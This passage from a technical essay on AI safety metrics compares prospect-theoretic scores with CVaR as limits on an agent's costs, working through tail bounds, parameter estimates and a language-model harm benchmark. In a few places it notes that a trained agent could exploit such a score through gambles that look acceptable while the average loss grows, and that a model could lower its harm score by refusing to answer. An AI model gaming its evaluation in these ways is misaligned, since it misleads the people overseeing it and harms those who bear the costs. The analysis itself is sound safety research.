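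The two curves explain this. For losses, the value function always favours gambling, because each further dollar lost hurts a little less. When a loss is rare, the weighting function works against gambling by overstating the loss's probability. When a loss is likely, the weighting function understates its probability, so both curves favour the gamble. With the median parameters and a single possible loss, the score switches to favouring the gamble at a loss probability of just under 25%.

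This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the score to measure safety. Compare an agent that loses 80 in every episode with one that loses 100 in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. The second agent has a higher mean loss (90), a higher CVaR and a higher worst-case loss. But its certainty equivalent is a loss of about 75, so a person with the 1992 parameters prefers it to the certain loss of 80. An agent trained to maximise such a score could learn to gamble when a loss is nearly certain, for a small chance of avoiding it entirely.

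Engineers who borrow the theory sometimes keep its prediction that people seek risk when facing losses but omit the reversal for unlikely losses. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021) train agents on a CPT cost to mimic human users. They give the example that people prefer a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $500. The 1992 parameters predict the opposite, since they make the gamble as bad as a sure loss of about $668. Prashanth and colleagues give a similar example that does fit the theory, in which people prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. The theory predicts risk-seeking for losses at even odds. "People take risks with losses" is therefore a poor summary of CPT for safety work, where the losses that matter most are usually rare.

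The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. All 25 mostly took risks with likely losses and avoided them with likely gains, but the other three also mostly took risks with rare losses. The losses in the running example are rare, so even in this small group a few people would probably have found the agent more acceptable than its mean cost suggests.

### How far the parameters vary

Later research supports the theory's general shape much better than it supports any particular set of parameter values. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so the 1992 figure of 2.25 looks somewhat high. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024)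 compares this with two earlier meta-analyses. One found 1.31 for financial gambles, and the other found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for choices between consumer brands.

These differences don't affect the sure loss of 10.4, because λ cancels out of that calculation. They matter a great deal when there are gains as well as losses. In the version where harmless episodes earn 60, the certainty equivalent is a gain of 11.4 with λ = 2.25, 15.0 with λ = 1.955 and 23.1 with λ = 1.31.

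For the other parameters, the broadest evidence comes from Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025). *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* combines 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries, though four fifths of the estimates come from university populations. Its measure of sensitivity to probability plays the same role as g, and a value of 1 means that people take probabilities at face value. The mean is 0.68, very close to the 1992 figure for losses, and the paper estimates a 99.2% probability that a future study would find a value below 1. So people do seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, at least when experimenters tell them the odds.

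Estimates of the tendency's size vary, and the middle half of the published values runs from 0.55 to 0.83. If these are values of g and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the certainty equivalent of the running example falls from 17.3 at 0.55 to 6.0 at 0.83. The result also depends on the curvature of the value function. Imai and colleagues' averages correspond to an exponent of about 0.71 for losses, well below the 1992 median of 0.88. With that exponent and g = 0.68, the certainty equivalent is only about 5.8, not far above the mean cost of 4.8. Replacing the 1992 medians with these averages therefore removes most of the apparent caution.

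Imai and colleagues recorded where each study took place, who took part, whether the money was real and how the researchers asked their questions, but together these features explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best single predictor is the method of questioning. Studies that ask people to choose from a list of sure amounts find lower sensitivity than studies that offer two gambles at a time. Imai and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, but it raises some doubt about a theory that attributes choices to stable preferences, since those shouldn't depend on how a question is asked.

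The disaster's 1% probability is a further problem because experimenters rarely include such extreme probabilities. The 1992 experiment did include a few. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equal to a sure loss of $14. Under a power curve, the second sure loss must be exactly twice the first. With the median parameters, the curve gives $5.1 and $10.2, which is too high for the first bet and too low for the second.

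Changing the formula also matters at 1%. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a popular alternative weighting function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g). With g = 0.69, it gives a 10% probability nearly the same weight as the 1992 curve, about 0.17. Data on moderate probabilities could hardly distinguish the two curves. But Prelec's function gives a 1% probability a weight of 0.057 instead of 0.040, which raises the certainty equivalent of the running example by a third, from 10.4 to 13.9.

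All of these estimates concern people who were told the odds. Imai and colleagues report that many studies of people who learn the odds by sampling find the opposite distortion, but their analysis excludes those studies. An operator who has watched an agent for hundreds of episodes is closer to the second group and may give rare disasters too little weight. Imai and colleagues also describe experiments suggesting that the usual distortion reflects difficulty with complex choices more than preferences about risk. In one experiment, a similar pattern appeared when the choice involved no risk but was equally complicated. If that is right, some of the premium over the mean cost in the running example may be a mistake that the person would want to correct.

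### Doubts about the theory itself

Other researchers question the structure of CPT as well as its parameters. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank, the central idea of the cumulative version. They found no evidence of even modest sensitivity to rank. The usual parameters imply changes about ten times as large as those they observed.

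This objection matters little for the running example. If the mishap's weight depended only on its own probability of 0.09, the weight would be about 0.160 instead of 0.130, and the certainty equivalent would rise from 10.4 to 11.0. The effect could be much larger for a cost with many possible values, because applying w separately to many small probabilities can overweight all of them at once. Tversky and Kahneman introduced cumulative weights partly to handle such gambles.

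Another objection is to CPT's separate treatment of gains and losses. Harrison and Ross (2017), in *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory and its implications*, review earlier studies and add new experimental data. They conclude that people choose in different ways, and that some follow ordinary expected utility theory. Among the choices that don't fit expected utility, more fit rank-dependent utility than CPT. Rank-dependent utility also reweights cumulative probabilities, but it has no reference point, so it doesn't treat losses separately from gains. Harrison and Ross attribute most apparent loss aversion to probability weighting, and little to a special dislike of outcomes framed as losses.

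If Harrison and Ross are right, many people would not show the reversal described above. Calling 60 the norm changes neither the money nor the probabilities, so a person with rank-dependent utility would value the agent the same before and after. The $70 experiment is evidence on the other side, and Tversky and Kahneman cite it as a result that the standard rank-dependent model cannot explain. Both findings could hold if people differ as much as Harrison and Ross believe.

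Harrison and Swarthout (2023) are harsher in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*. They accept that the theory grew out of real observations but conclude that it must explain their data much better to be taken seriously. They estimated the full set of CPT parameters from undergraduates and MBA students who faced real losses, whereas much of the literature estimates only some of the parameters or borrows them from earlier work. Even the shape of the weighting function is disputed. *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions* (2023) reports estimates that assume no particular formula for either curve and contradict the usual shape.

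### A comparison with CVaR

*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compares CPT and CVaR directly as descriptions of human choice. The researchers asked 82 people at a university to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. In each of nine trials, participants chose one of three routes to the milk section. The quickest took 5 minutes but passed the most sick people, the slowest took 20 minutes and passed the fewest, and the third was in between. The researchers then measured the distance between each person's choices and each model's predictions, with zero meaning a perfect match. The average distance was 0.40 for expected risk, 0.30 for CVaR and 0.20 for CPT, and they concluded that CPT describes people best.

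Under the scoring method Suresh and colleagues used, CPT could not fit worse than CVaR. They worked out three patterns of choice: one that minimised expected risk, a cautious one from CVaR and a "risk-insensitive" one from CPT. They scored CVaR on whichever of the first two was closer to a person's choices, and CPT on the closest of all three. They did this because CPT is flexible enough to reproduce the other two patterns, which is true. But under this method an extra pattern can never worsen a model's fit, even if it has nothing to do with how people think. On their own, the cautious and risk-insensitive patterns were each 0.30 away from the participants' choices on average. A fairer test would fit each model to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest, though nine trials per person leave little data for this.

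The study does give good evidence that people differ. Some participants chose the safest route in every trial, others always chose the riskiest, and no one followed expected risk throughout. Their answers to a standard questionnaire about risk-taking were essentially uncorrelated with the routes they chose, so a developer probably can't learn how users feel about an agent's risks by asking them whether they enjoy taking risks.

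### Whose indifference

A score of −17.6 therefore has to be attributed to someone whose preferences it represents. The most natural choice is a single person whose parameters have been measured using questions similar to the decision at hand. Even then the score is noisy. When the 1992 experiment repeated six gambles in different sessions, the correlation between the students' original and repeated answers averaged only 0.55.

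Tversky and Kahneman took the median of each parameter separately, so there may have been no student with all four values. A score that uses these published medians describes a hypothetical person who is typical in each respect, which can be useful for predicting the average response of a large group. Finger and colleagues (2023) review 17 studies of 2,324 European farmers and find that in every study the farmers, on average, disliked risk, disliked losses more than they liked gains and overweighted small probabilities. But the farmers' preferences also differed widely, both within and between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one farmer.

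Agents usually affect more than one person. Prashanth and colleagues propose CPT as an objective for systems that serve one or possibly several people, and their main example is travellers in a city's traffic. Suppose three users of the running example have g equal to 0.55, 0.69 and 0.83 but are otherwise the same. Their certainty equivalents are 17.3, 10.4 and 6.0. If a competitor offers a service that always costs 8, the first two users would switch and the third would stay. If it always costs 12, only the first would switch.

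The middle user's score correctly predicts what most of the three would do at either price, but it doesn't give an indifference point for the group, because no price leaves all three indifferent. A developer who knows how the parameters vary among users could report the range of certainty equivalents, here 6.0 to 17.3, or the share of users who would accept the agent at a given price. Either would be more informative than a single score, but both require measuring the parameters of the people who will bear the costs, and those people may not be the ones operating the agent.

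## Whether a prospect-theoretic score can bound the tail

An agent with a cost of 10.4 in every episode has the same CPT score as the running example but a much lower CVaR, so the score does not determine the tail. A limit on the score may still bound the tail, as a limit on the mean does through Markov's inequality. This depends on the shapes of the value and weighting functions and, above all, on whether the score includes gains. A limit on the loss-only score with the 1992 parameters bounds the CVaR, but if the score includes gains, limiting it does not bound the tail unless something else caps the gains.

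### CVaR as a prospect-theoretic score

Suppose that only losses count, that felt loss equals actual loss, and that the weighting function is w(p) = min(p/α, 1), which rises linearly from 0 to 1 at p = α and then stays flat. With α = 0.05, the score of the running example is the sum of two parts. For z between 0 and 20, the probability of a cost above z is 0.10, which gets a weight of 1 and contributes 20. For z between 20 and 300, the probability is 0.01, which gets a weight of 0.2 and contributes 0.2 × 280 = 56. The total is 76, which equals the CVaR.

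*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) lists this function among its standard examples of distortions, the name in finance for weighting functions. With this function, a CPT score reproduces CVaR, as Prashanth and colleagues remarked it could. The claim that CPT scores have no tail interpretation is therefore not true of the whole family. However, the function is an odd description of how a person weighs risk, because it treats a 5% chance of a loss as a certainty and multiplies every smaller probability by 20.

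Many other weighting functions work nearly as well. A weighting function w is concave if each further bit of probability adds no more weight than the bit before. With linear value and a concave w, the loss-only score is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions, as *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) explains. *Systemic Risk* (2019) credits Wirch and Hardy with proving that this linear-value score is coherent exactly when w is concave. With w(p) = √p, the running example scores 20 × √0.10 + 280 × √0.01, or about 34.3. The average puts half its weight on the plain mean and about 11% on CVaRs at tail fractions below 0.05.

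The 1992 weighting function is not concave, because it flattens in the middle and steepens again towards p = 1. The last few percentage points of probability therefore add a lot of weight, so the preference for a 90% chance of losing 100 over a sure loss of 80 holds even with linear value, where the gamble scores as a loss of 77.5.

This defect matters less when harms are rare. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) uses the smallest concave function that lies on or above a given weighting function. For VaR, whose weighting function jumps from 0 to 1 at α, this is CVaR's weighting function. For the 1992 loss curve, a numerical calculation shows that it follows the curve up to p of about 0.127 and then a straight line to 1. If an agent causes losses in fewer than about 12.7% of episodes, its linear-value score is therefore already a weighted average of CVaRs. This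 includes the running example, where losses occur in 10% of episodes.

### What a limit on the loss-only score guarantees

The value function in the 1992 theory is curved, so the argument about averages of CVaRs does not apply directly. The bounds below have short proofs from the definition of the score, but they are not published theorems.

Let the loss-only score be at most B, and pick any cost t. Its felt value is λt^b. For every z below that value, the probability that the felt loss exceeds z is at least P(C ≥ t). The integral that defines the score is then at least λt^b × w(P(C ≥ t)), which gives

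w(P(C ≥ t)) ≤ B/(λt^b).

In the running example, B is 17.6 and a loss of 300 has a felt value of 340.4, so the right-hand side is about 0.052. The weighting function reaches 0.052 at a probability of about 1.5%. Someone who knows only the score and the parameters can therefore conclude that costs of 300 or more occur in at most about 1.5% of episodes, while the true figure is 1%. The table below compares this bound with αd/t, the bound that follows from a CVaR limit.

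| Cost t | Most frequent it can be, given CVaR ≤ 76 at α = 0.05 | Most frequent it can be, given a loss-only score ≤ 17.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.27% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.038% | 0.016% |

For very large costs t, the score gives a tighter bound than CVaR. The CVaR bound falls in proportion to 1/t. The bound from the score falls faster, roughly as t^(−b/g) with b/g about 1.28, because the 1992 weighting function is close to p^g for small p.

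A similar argument limits the average cost of the worst episodes. Start with linear value and λ = 1, and suppose that the ratio w(p)/p does not rise as p goes from 0 to α. Then w(p) is at least w(α) × min(p/α, 1) for every p. If p is at or above α, this holds because w is increasing. If p is below α, it holds because of the ratio. Substituting P(C > z) for p and integrating over z turns the right-hand side into w(α) × CVaR(α), so

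CVaR(α) ≤ B/w(α).

With a curved value function, the matching condition is that w(p)/p^b does not rise up to α, with b at most 1. The bound becomes

CVaR(α) ≤ (B/(λw(α)))^(1/b).

The proof needs one extra step, an upper bound on CVaR(α)^b. Let F(t) = min(P(C > t)/α, 1), and let G(t) be the integral of F from 0 to t, so that G(t) approaches CVaR(α) as t grows. F never increases, so G(t) ≥ t × F(t). The derivative of G^b is b × G^(b−1) × F, which is at most b × t^(b−1) × F^b because b ≤ 1. Integrating both sides shows that CVaR(α)^b ≤ the integral of b × t^(b−1) × F(t)^b over t ≥ 0. The condition on the ratio gives w(P(C > t)) ≥ w(α) × F(t)^b, so the score is at least λ × w(α) × CVaR(α)^b.

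The 1992 parameters meet the condition. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, w(p)/p^b decreases as p rises to 0.5 whenever b is at least g, and for losses b is 0.88 and g is 0.69. At α = 0.05 the weight is about 0.111, so a score of 17.6 guarantees a CVaR of at most 125. The true CVaR is 76. The score alone can't give a tighter bound, because an agent that loses 125 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise also scores 17.6.

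The guarantee is easier to use when stated in money. Loss aversion cancels, as it did for the certainty equivalent, and the CVaR at 0.05 is at most about 12.1 times the certainty equivalent. For a certainty equivalent of 10.4, the limit is about 125, as before. With exponents of 0.71 and 0.68, which correspond to the averages in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, the condition barely holds and the factor rises to about 21.

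The bound is arithmetic, so it holds for any score with suitable parameters, even if no one has the preferences that CPT describes. But the developer must know which parameters the score uses.

### When the average escapes

The score can bound the CVaR only if b is at least g. Suppose b is below g and an agent causes a loss of p^(−g/b) with probability p and no loss otherwise. The felt loss is λ × p^(−g) and the weight is close to p^g, so the score stays near λ however small p is. The mean loss is p^(1−g/b), which grows without limit as p shrinks because g/b is greater than 1, and the CVaR grows with it.

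Published estimates differ on whether the value exponent is larger than the weighting exponent. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, list seven studies. The two with separate figures for losses put the value exponent above the weighting exponent (0.88 against 0.69, and 0.92 against 0.70), while Camerer and Ho put it below (0.37 against 0.56). The next table lists rarer losses that have exactly the same loss-only score as a 1% chance of losing 300, first under the 1992 parameters and then under Camerer and Ho's.

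| Probability of the loss | Size, 1992 parameters | CVaR at 0.05 | Size, b = 0.37 and g = 0.56 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 1,750 | 35 | 7,770 | 155 |
| 0.01% | 10,500 | 21 | 236,000 | 473 |

Under the 1992 parameters, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,750 scores the same as a 1% chance of losing 300, although its mean loss is lower (1.75 against 3). A limit on this score therefore restricts rare disasters more than a limit on CVaR at 0.05, which would let the rarer loss grow to 3,000. Under the other parameters, the rarer loss can grow to 236,000 before it scores as badly as the 1% chance of losing 300. The bound on frequency still holds there because its proof doesn't use the exponents. The proof does need the weighting function w to be increasing, and Rieger and Wang found that Tversky and Kahneman's formula for w fails this condition when its exponent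 is below about 0.28.

Rieger and Wang asked when a CPT score is finite. In the St. Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss before that. The mean prize is infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. A concave utility function solves the puzzle for realistic gambles, since any gamble with a finite mean then has finite expected utility. Rieger and Wang proved that concavity does not guarantee a finite score under CPT, because the weighting function is infinitely steep at zero and can inflate a long tail faster than the value function shrinks it. The score is finite for every gamble with a finite mean if the value exponents are below the weighting exponents, and they show by example that this condition is sharp. Blavatskyy, in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, derived the same inequality from the St. Petersburg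 gamble and found that six of eight well-known studies violate it.

A limit on the score can control the tail because the score can be infinite even when the mean cost is finite, though economists have treated this as a problem for the theory. If b is below g, every cost with a finite mean has a finite score, but a limit on the score does not control the mean. If b is above g, the limit controls the mean and the CVaR, but some costs with a finite mean have an infinite score. Among these power curves, with neither exponent above 1, only b = g = 1 gives every cost with a finite mean a finite score and also lets the limit control the mean and the CVaR. CVaR is an example of this case, since its value function is linear and its weighting function starts as a straight line.

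Suppose an agent's cost exceeds t with probability t^(−1.2) for every t above 1. Its mean cost is 6 and its CVaR at 0.05 is about 73, so it passes a CVaR limit of 76, but its 1992 loss-only score is infinite. Mao, Stupfler and Yang (2023), in *Asymptotic Properties of Generalized Shortfall Risk Measures for Heavy-tailed Risks*, show that when the tail falls as t^(−a), the score is finite only if a × g is at least b. Here a × g is 0.83 and b is 0.88. If costs have a maximum, as they probably do for most agents whose liabilities have a legal or physical ceiling, the score is always finite, but it can depend on where the developer sets the maximum.

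Rieger and Wang's repairs would undo the tail guarantee. One caps the value function, so that losses beyond some size feel no worse. A 1% chance of a loss at the cap then scores the same as a 1% chance of a loss a thousand times larger. Another uses a weighting function with a finite slope at zero, for which they offer a cubic polynomial. That amounts to g = 1, and with b at 0.88 the score again fails the condition for bounding the tail. Both repairs are sensible for modeling someone who buys lottery tickets, but a developer who copied them into a safety limit would lose control over large costs without any visible sign.

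### Gains that cancel losses

So far, no gains have offset the losses. A full CPT score subtracts losses from gains, so a large enough gain can offset any loss and keep the total above a required minimum, whether that minimum is zero or −17.6.

No limit on the total score implies a limit on the CVaR, because large enough gains in harmless episodes can offset a disaster of any size. In the running example, the score was −17.6 without gains and +8.5 when harmless episodes earned 60. If the disaster's loss is 30,000 instead of 300, the loss part of the score rises to about 781. Gains of about 2,850 per harmless episode then bring the total score to zero, while the CVaR is 6,016. CVaR also lets gains offset losses, but only gains that fall within the worst 5% of episodes.

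This agent earns more than 2,200 per episode on average, but the score does not guarantee a good average either. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* that, under virtually all the functional forms in use, a firm can offer such consumers gambles that they accept and that earn the firm an arbitrarily large average profit.

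Suppose, under the 1992 parameters, that an agent loses 1,000 in every episode except one in a million, when it gains 37 million. The rare gain adds only 37 to the mean, so the agent loses about 963 per episode on average. Its score is still positive, because the weighting function treats a one-in-a-million chance of a gain as about 219 in a million, and an evaluator with a reference point of zero would accept the gamble. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor leaves the sign of the score unchanged, so the average loss can be arbitrarily large. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, by Liu, Miller and Psomas, begins from a similar observation about a seller who designs extreme lotteries for a mildly optimistic buyer. A training procedure that maximises a CPT score would likewise find such a gamble if the environment offered it, even without any intent to exploit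 the evaluator.

Greater loss aversion raises the gain needed to offset a disaster, but a large enough gain still offsets it. Doubling the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 2.25 to 4.5 raises the gain that balances the 30,000 disaster from about 2,850 to about 6,270. *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (2007) finds that greater loss aversion makes an investor's CPT problem more likely to have a sensible solution, but that investor can choose only among gambles that a market offers at market prices. Without that restriction, raising λ alone cannot bound the tail.

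A cap on gains restores the guarantee. If no episode can gain more than M, the gains part of the score is at most M^b, because no weight exceeds 1. A total score of at least −B then implies a loss part of at most B + M^b, to which the earlier bounds apply. With M = 60 and a required score of at least zero, the loss part is at most 36.7, and the CVaR of the losses at α = 0.05 is at most 289. The actual CVaR is 76, so the bound is loose. A developer who wants a tail guarantee would do better to limit the loss part alone.

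### Capital for a prospect-theoretic evaluator

Tiantian Mao and Jun Cai proposed in 2018 a way of turning a CPT evaluation into an amount of money, much like the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone's certification agency would demand. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory*, restate it in a simple form. Someone sets aside capital x against the cost C. If the cost exceeds x, the evaluator counts the excess as a loss, and if it is lower, the evaluator counts the money left over as a gain. The measure is the least capital that makes the position acceptable:

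capital = the smallest x for which the CPT score of x − C is at least zero.

For the running example and the 1992 parameters, the required capital is about 24.3. With that much set aside, a disaster leaves a shortfall of 275.7, which contributes about −12.5 to the score. The harmless episodes leave 24.3 over and the mishaps leave 4.3, and together they contribute +12.5. The capital is higher than the certainty equivalent of 10.4 because the money left over has to offset a shortfall that the evaluator weights more than twice as heavily as an equal gain.

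The capital avoids several problems with the raw score. It is in dollars, and switching to cents multiplies it by 100. Adding 10 to every cost adds 10 to the capital. Doubling every cost doubles the capital, because the 1992 exponents are the same for gains and losses. Three of the four coherence conditions hold.

Zhang and Xu also allow for uncertainty about the evaluator's parameters. They collect every value and weighting function consistent with the evaluator's answers to questions such as the most they would pay to avoid a given risk, and then require enough capital to satisfy all of them. They prove that this amount equals the largest capital that any of them requires on its own. If λ could be either 1.955 or 2.25, for instance, the capitals for the running example are about 21.7 and 24.3, so the requirement is about 24.3.

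Actuaries have a standard test for whether this capital treats tails sensibly. A stop-loss contract pays whatever part of a cost exceeds an agreed amount s. One cost is larger than another in stop-loss order if the average payment, E[max(C − s, 0)], is at least as high for every s. A measure passes the test if it respects this order, meaning that it never rates the larger cost as safer. CVaR passes because Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula uses the same expression, which makes the larger cost's CVaR at least as high at every tail fraction.

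Mao and Cai proved that their capital respects stop-loss order exactly when the evaluator's functions meet certain conditions. The same conditions make the capital a convex risk measure, meaning that a mixture of two positions never requires more capital than the same mixture of their separate capitals. In terms of gains and losses, the conditions are as follows.

| Condition | 1992 parameters |
|---|---|
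| Each further unit of gain matters no more than the one before | Met (exponent 0.88) |
| Each further unit of loss hurts at least as much as the one before | Not met (exponent 0.88) |
| The weighting function for losses is concave | Not met |
| The weighting function for gains is convex | Not met |
| Losses are steep enough at the reference point, relative to gains, to outweigh the weighting functions | Not met |

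Near the reference point, the value function is steeper for losses than for gains by a factor λ of 2.25. The last condition requires that, for every p, λ be at least the slope of the gain weighting function at p divided by the slope of the loss weighting function at 1 − p. With exponents of 0.61 and 0.69, this ratio of slopes grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so no finite λ would satisfy the condition.

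The failure can be very large. A certain cost of 900 needs capital of 900. The agent that loses 1,000 almost every time but has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 37 million has a larger cost in stop-loss order, yet it needs no capital because its CPT score is already positive at x = 0. The failures may be much smaller when costs cannot be negative. For example, a cost of 100 in 95% of episodes, and zero otherwise, needs capital of about 95.4. Replacing the 100 with an even chance of 95 or 105 spreads the cost out without changing the mean, yet the capital falls to about 95.2.

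Different parameters could pass the test, such as a value function that is linear in both gains and losses, a weighting function that is concave for losses and convex for gains, and enough loss aversion. But Tversky and Kahneman fitted different curves, and the conflict is not limited to their experiment. *Risk Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* shows that the raw score has the same problem. An evaluator who always dislikes a wider spread must have a convex weighting function for gains and a concave one for losses, and, if those functions are continuous, a concave utility function as well. Prospect theory exists partly to describe people who gamble to escape a likely loss, and these people do not dislike every wider spread.

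The capital limits the tail even though it does not respect stop-loss order. If capital K is enough and no cost is negative, the money left over never exceeds K, so the gains part of the score is at most K^b. The loss part, which depends on the excess of the cost over K, is therefore also at most K^b. With the 1992 parameters, the bound for loss-only scores then limits the CVaR of that excess at α = 0.05 to 4.8 times K, and the CVaR of the whole cost to 5.8 times K, or about 142 in the running example. A regulator could enforce such a ceiling, but a developer who used the same capital to choose between two agents below it might pick the one with the heavier tail.

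## Choosing the cost, the tail fraction and the limit

The guarantees of a CVaR limit hold for any random number, whether or not it measures harm. Before setting a limit of 76, a developer has to decide what a cost of 1 means and what stretch of activity to count costs over. These decisions can affect which agents pass as much as α and d can.

### A scale on which differences count

CVaR is an average, so it depends on the distances between costs as well as their order. Within the worst 5% of episodes, raising one cost by 100 and lowering ten others by 10 each leaves CVaR unchanged, provided the ten stay in the tail. Anyone who sets a CVaR limit accepts that exchange. People can argue about whether it is fair when costs are measured in money or hours of outage, but it may have no meaning for severity grades, which only rank outcomes.

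Suppose a team compares the running example with a second agent, which costs 70 in 5% of episodes and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.05 the CVaRs are 76 and 70, so the second agent looks safer. The team then replaces the costs with incident grades, with 1 for a cost of 20, 2 for a cost of 70 and 3 for a cost of 300. The running example now has a CVaR of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and the second agent has a CVaR of 2, so the running example looks safer. The order by VaR can't reverse in this way, because the VaR of the grades is the grade assigned to the VaR of the costs.

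*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) reports CVaR for eleven language models on a scale of this uncertain kind. Each model answered the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every answer without being told which model wrote it. Their ratings give each answer a score from 0 to 1 for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (factual soundness and the handling of uncertainty).

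Abhishek and colleagues combine the four scores into one score, H, by subtracting each from 1, multiplying the results together and subtracting the product from 1. If the scores were independent probabilities, H would be the probability of at least one failure, but the researchers stress that the scores are not probabilities. Bad answers bunch near H = 1, so the researchers spread them out with a logarithm, L = −log(1 − H). Their main statistic is the average L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 for each model.

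| Model | Mean of L | CVaR of L | CVaR of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The tail of Llama 3.1 405B is five times as bad as that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the L scale and 1.3 times as bad on the H scale. Both columns summarise the same answers, and L always rises with H, so the worst prompts are the same on both scales. Abhishek and colleagues call H and L "ordinally meaningful", which means that a higher score is worse but the size of a difference need not mean anything. By that standard, neither ratio measures how much more harm one model does than the other.

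The choice of scale can also decide which model passes. Abhishek and colleagues suggest admitting only models whose CVaR of L is below some tolerance. A tolerance of 3.88 would admit Gemini 2.5 Pro and exclude Qwen3, while a tolerance of 0.969 on the CVaR of H would do the opposite. A different set of prompts might reorder two models this close, but both rankings here use the same set of answers, so the reversal isn't due to sampling error.

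The scale of L also depends on a technical constant. Abhishek and colleagues add one millionth inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, not to estimate how harmful an answer is. If all three judges give an answer the maximum score on any dimension, its L is therefore at least about 13.8. With a constant of one billionth, that minimum would be about 20.7.

Limiting the CVaR of L to 1.689 still guarantees that at most 5% of the prompts have an L above 1.689, or equivalently an H above about 0.815. This guarantee holds under any relabelling of the scores that keeps their order. Similarly, if one model's worst answer scores no higher than the other's worst, its second worst no higher than the other's second worst, and so on through the tail, then its CVaR is no higher on any increasing scale. The reversal shows that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen3 beats the other in this rank-by-rank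 comparison.

Either statement applies only to these prompts and judges, with one answer per prompt. Prompts account for 25.8% of the variation in L and models for 13.9%. A model can also lower its score by refusing to answer. Abhishek and colleagues accept these limitations and recommend sorting models into broad tiers. That seems a sensible use of ordinal scores, but a numerical budget for harm would need a better scale.

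### Steps, episodes and days

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 episodes a day and meets a limit of d at α = 0.01. The worst 1% comes to about 100 episodes a day, or one every quarter of an hour, and the limit lets those episodes cost d each on average. In the running example, the CVaR at α = 0.01 is 300, so a limit of 300 allows 100 disasters a day, at a total cost of 30,000. For the tail to contain about one episode a year, α would have to be one in 3.65 million.

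The developer could instead limit the CVaR of a whole day's total cost. The result depends on whether episodes fail together. If they are independent, a day of the running example costs 48,000 on average, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is only about 54,000, because differences between episodes largely average out over 10,000 of them. But copies of one model can share a fault. In the extreme case, every episode in a day has the same outcome, so one day in a hundred costs 3 million and the daily CVaR is 760,000. A single episode has the same distribution of costs in both cases, so no limit on single episodes can distinguish them.

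Measuring cost over too short a unit can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and each step has a 0.01% chance of a disaster that costs 300, with at most one disaster per episode. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 0.6 for each step and 60 for the whole episode. Chapman and colleagues note this difference when comparing their criterion, which covers a whole run, with an earlier one that limits the CVaR of each state separately.

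The cost of an episode can be measured as the total or as the largest cost at any moment. Chapman and colleagues use the largest because flooding depends on the peak. In a stormwater system, the rate at which water leaves an uncontrolled outlet depends on the level behind it at that moment, so an hour of slightly high water doesn't add up to a flood. Money lost does add up, so an agent that loses 10 in each of 20 steps has lost 200, though its largest loss is 10. If costs are never negative, the largest is at most the total, so a CVaR limit on the total also covers the largest, but not vice versa.

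The unit is easy to misread in work on language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to improve the worst fraction α of its responses to each prompt, then averages the result over prompts. In terms of costs, suppose that 99 of 100 equally common prompts always get a harmless response, with cost 0, and one always gets a response that costs 100. Each prompt's CVaR is its constant cost, so the average over prompts is 1. The CVaR of all the responses together, at α = 0.05, is 20.

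The averaged figure can never be higher than the pooled one. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula, the pooled figure uses a single s for all prompts, whereas the averaged figure uses the best s for each prompt, which cannot raise the total. A limit on the averaged figure is therefore weaker than the same limit on the pooled figure. Liu and colleagues' reward also includes a penalty for departing from the original model, so a response can fall into the tail partly because training has made it much more likely.

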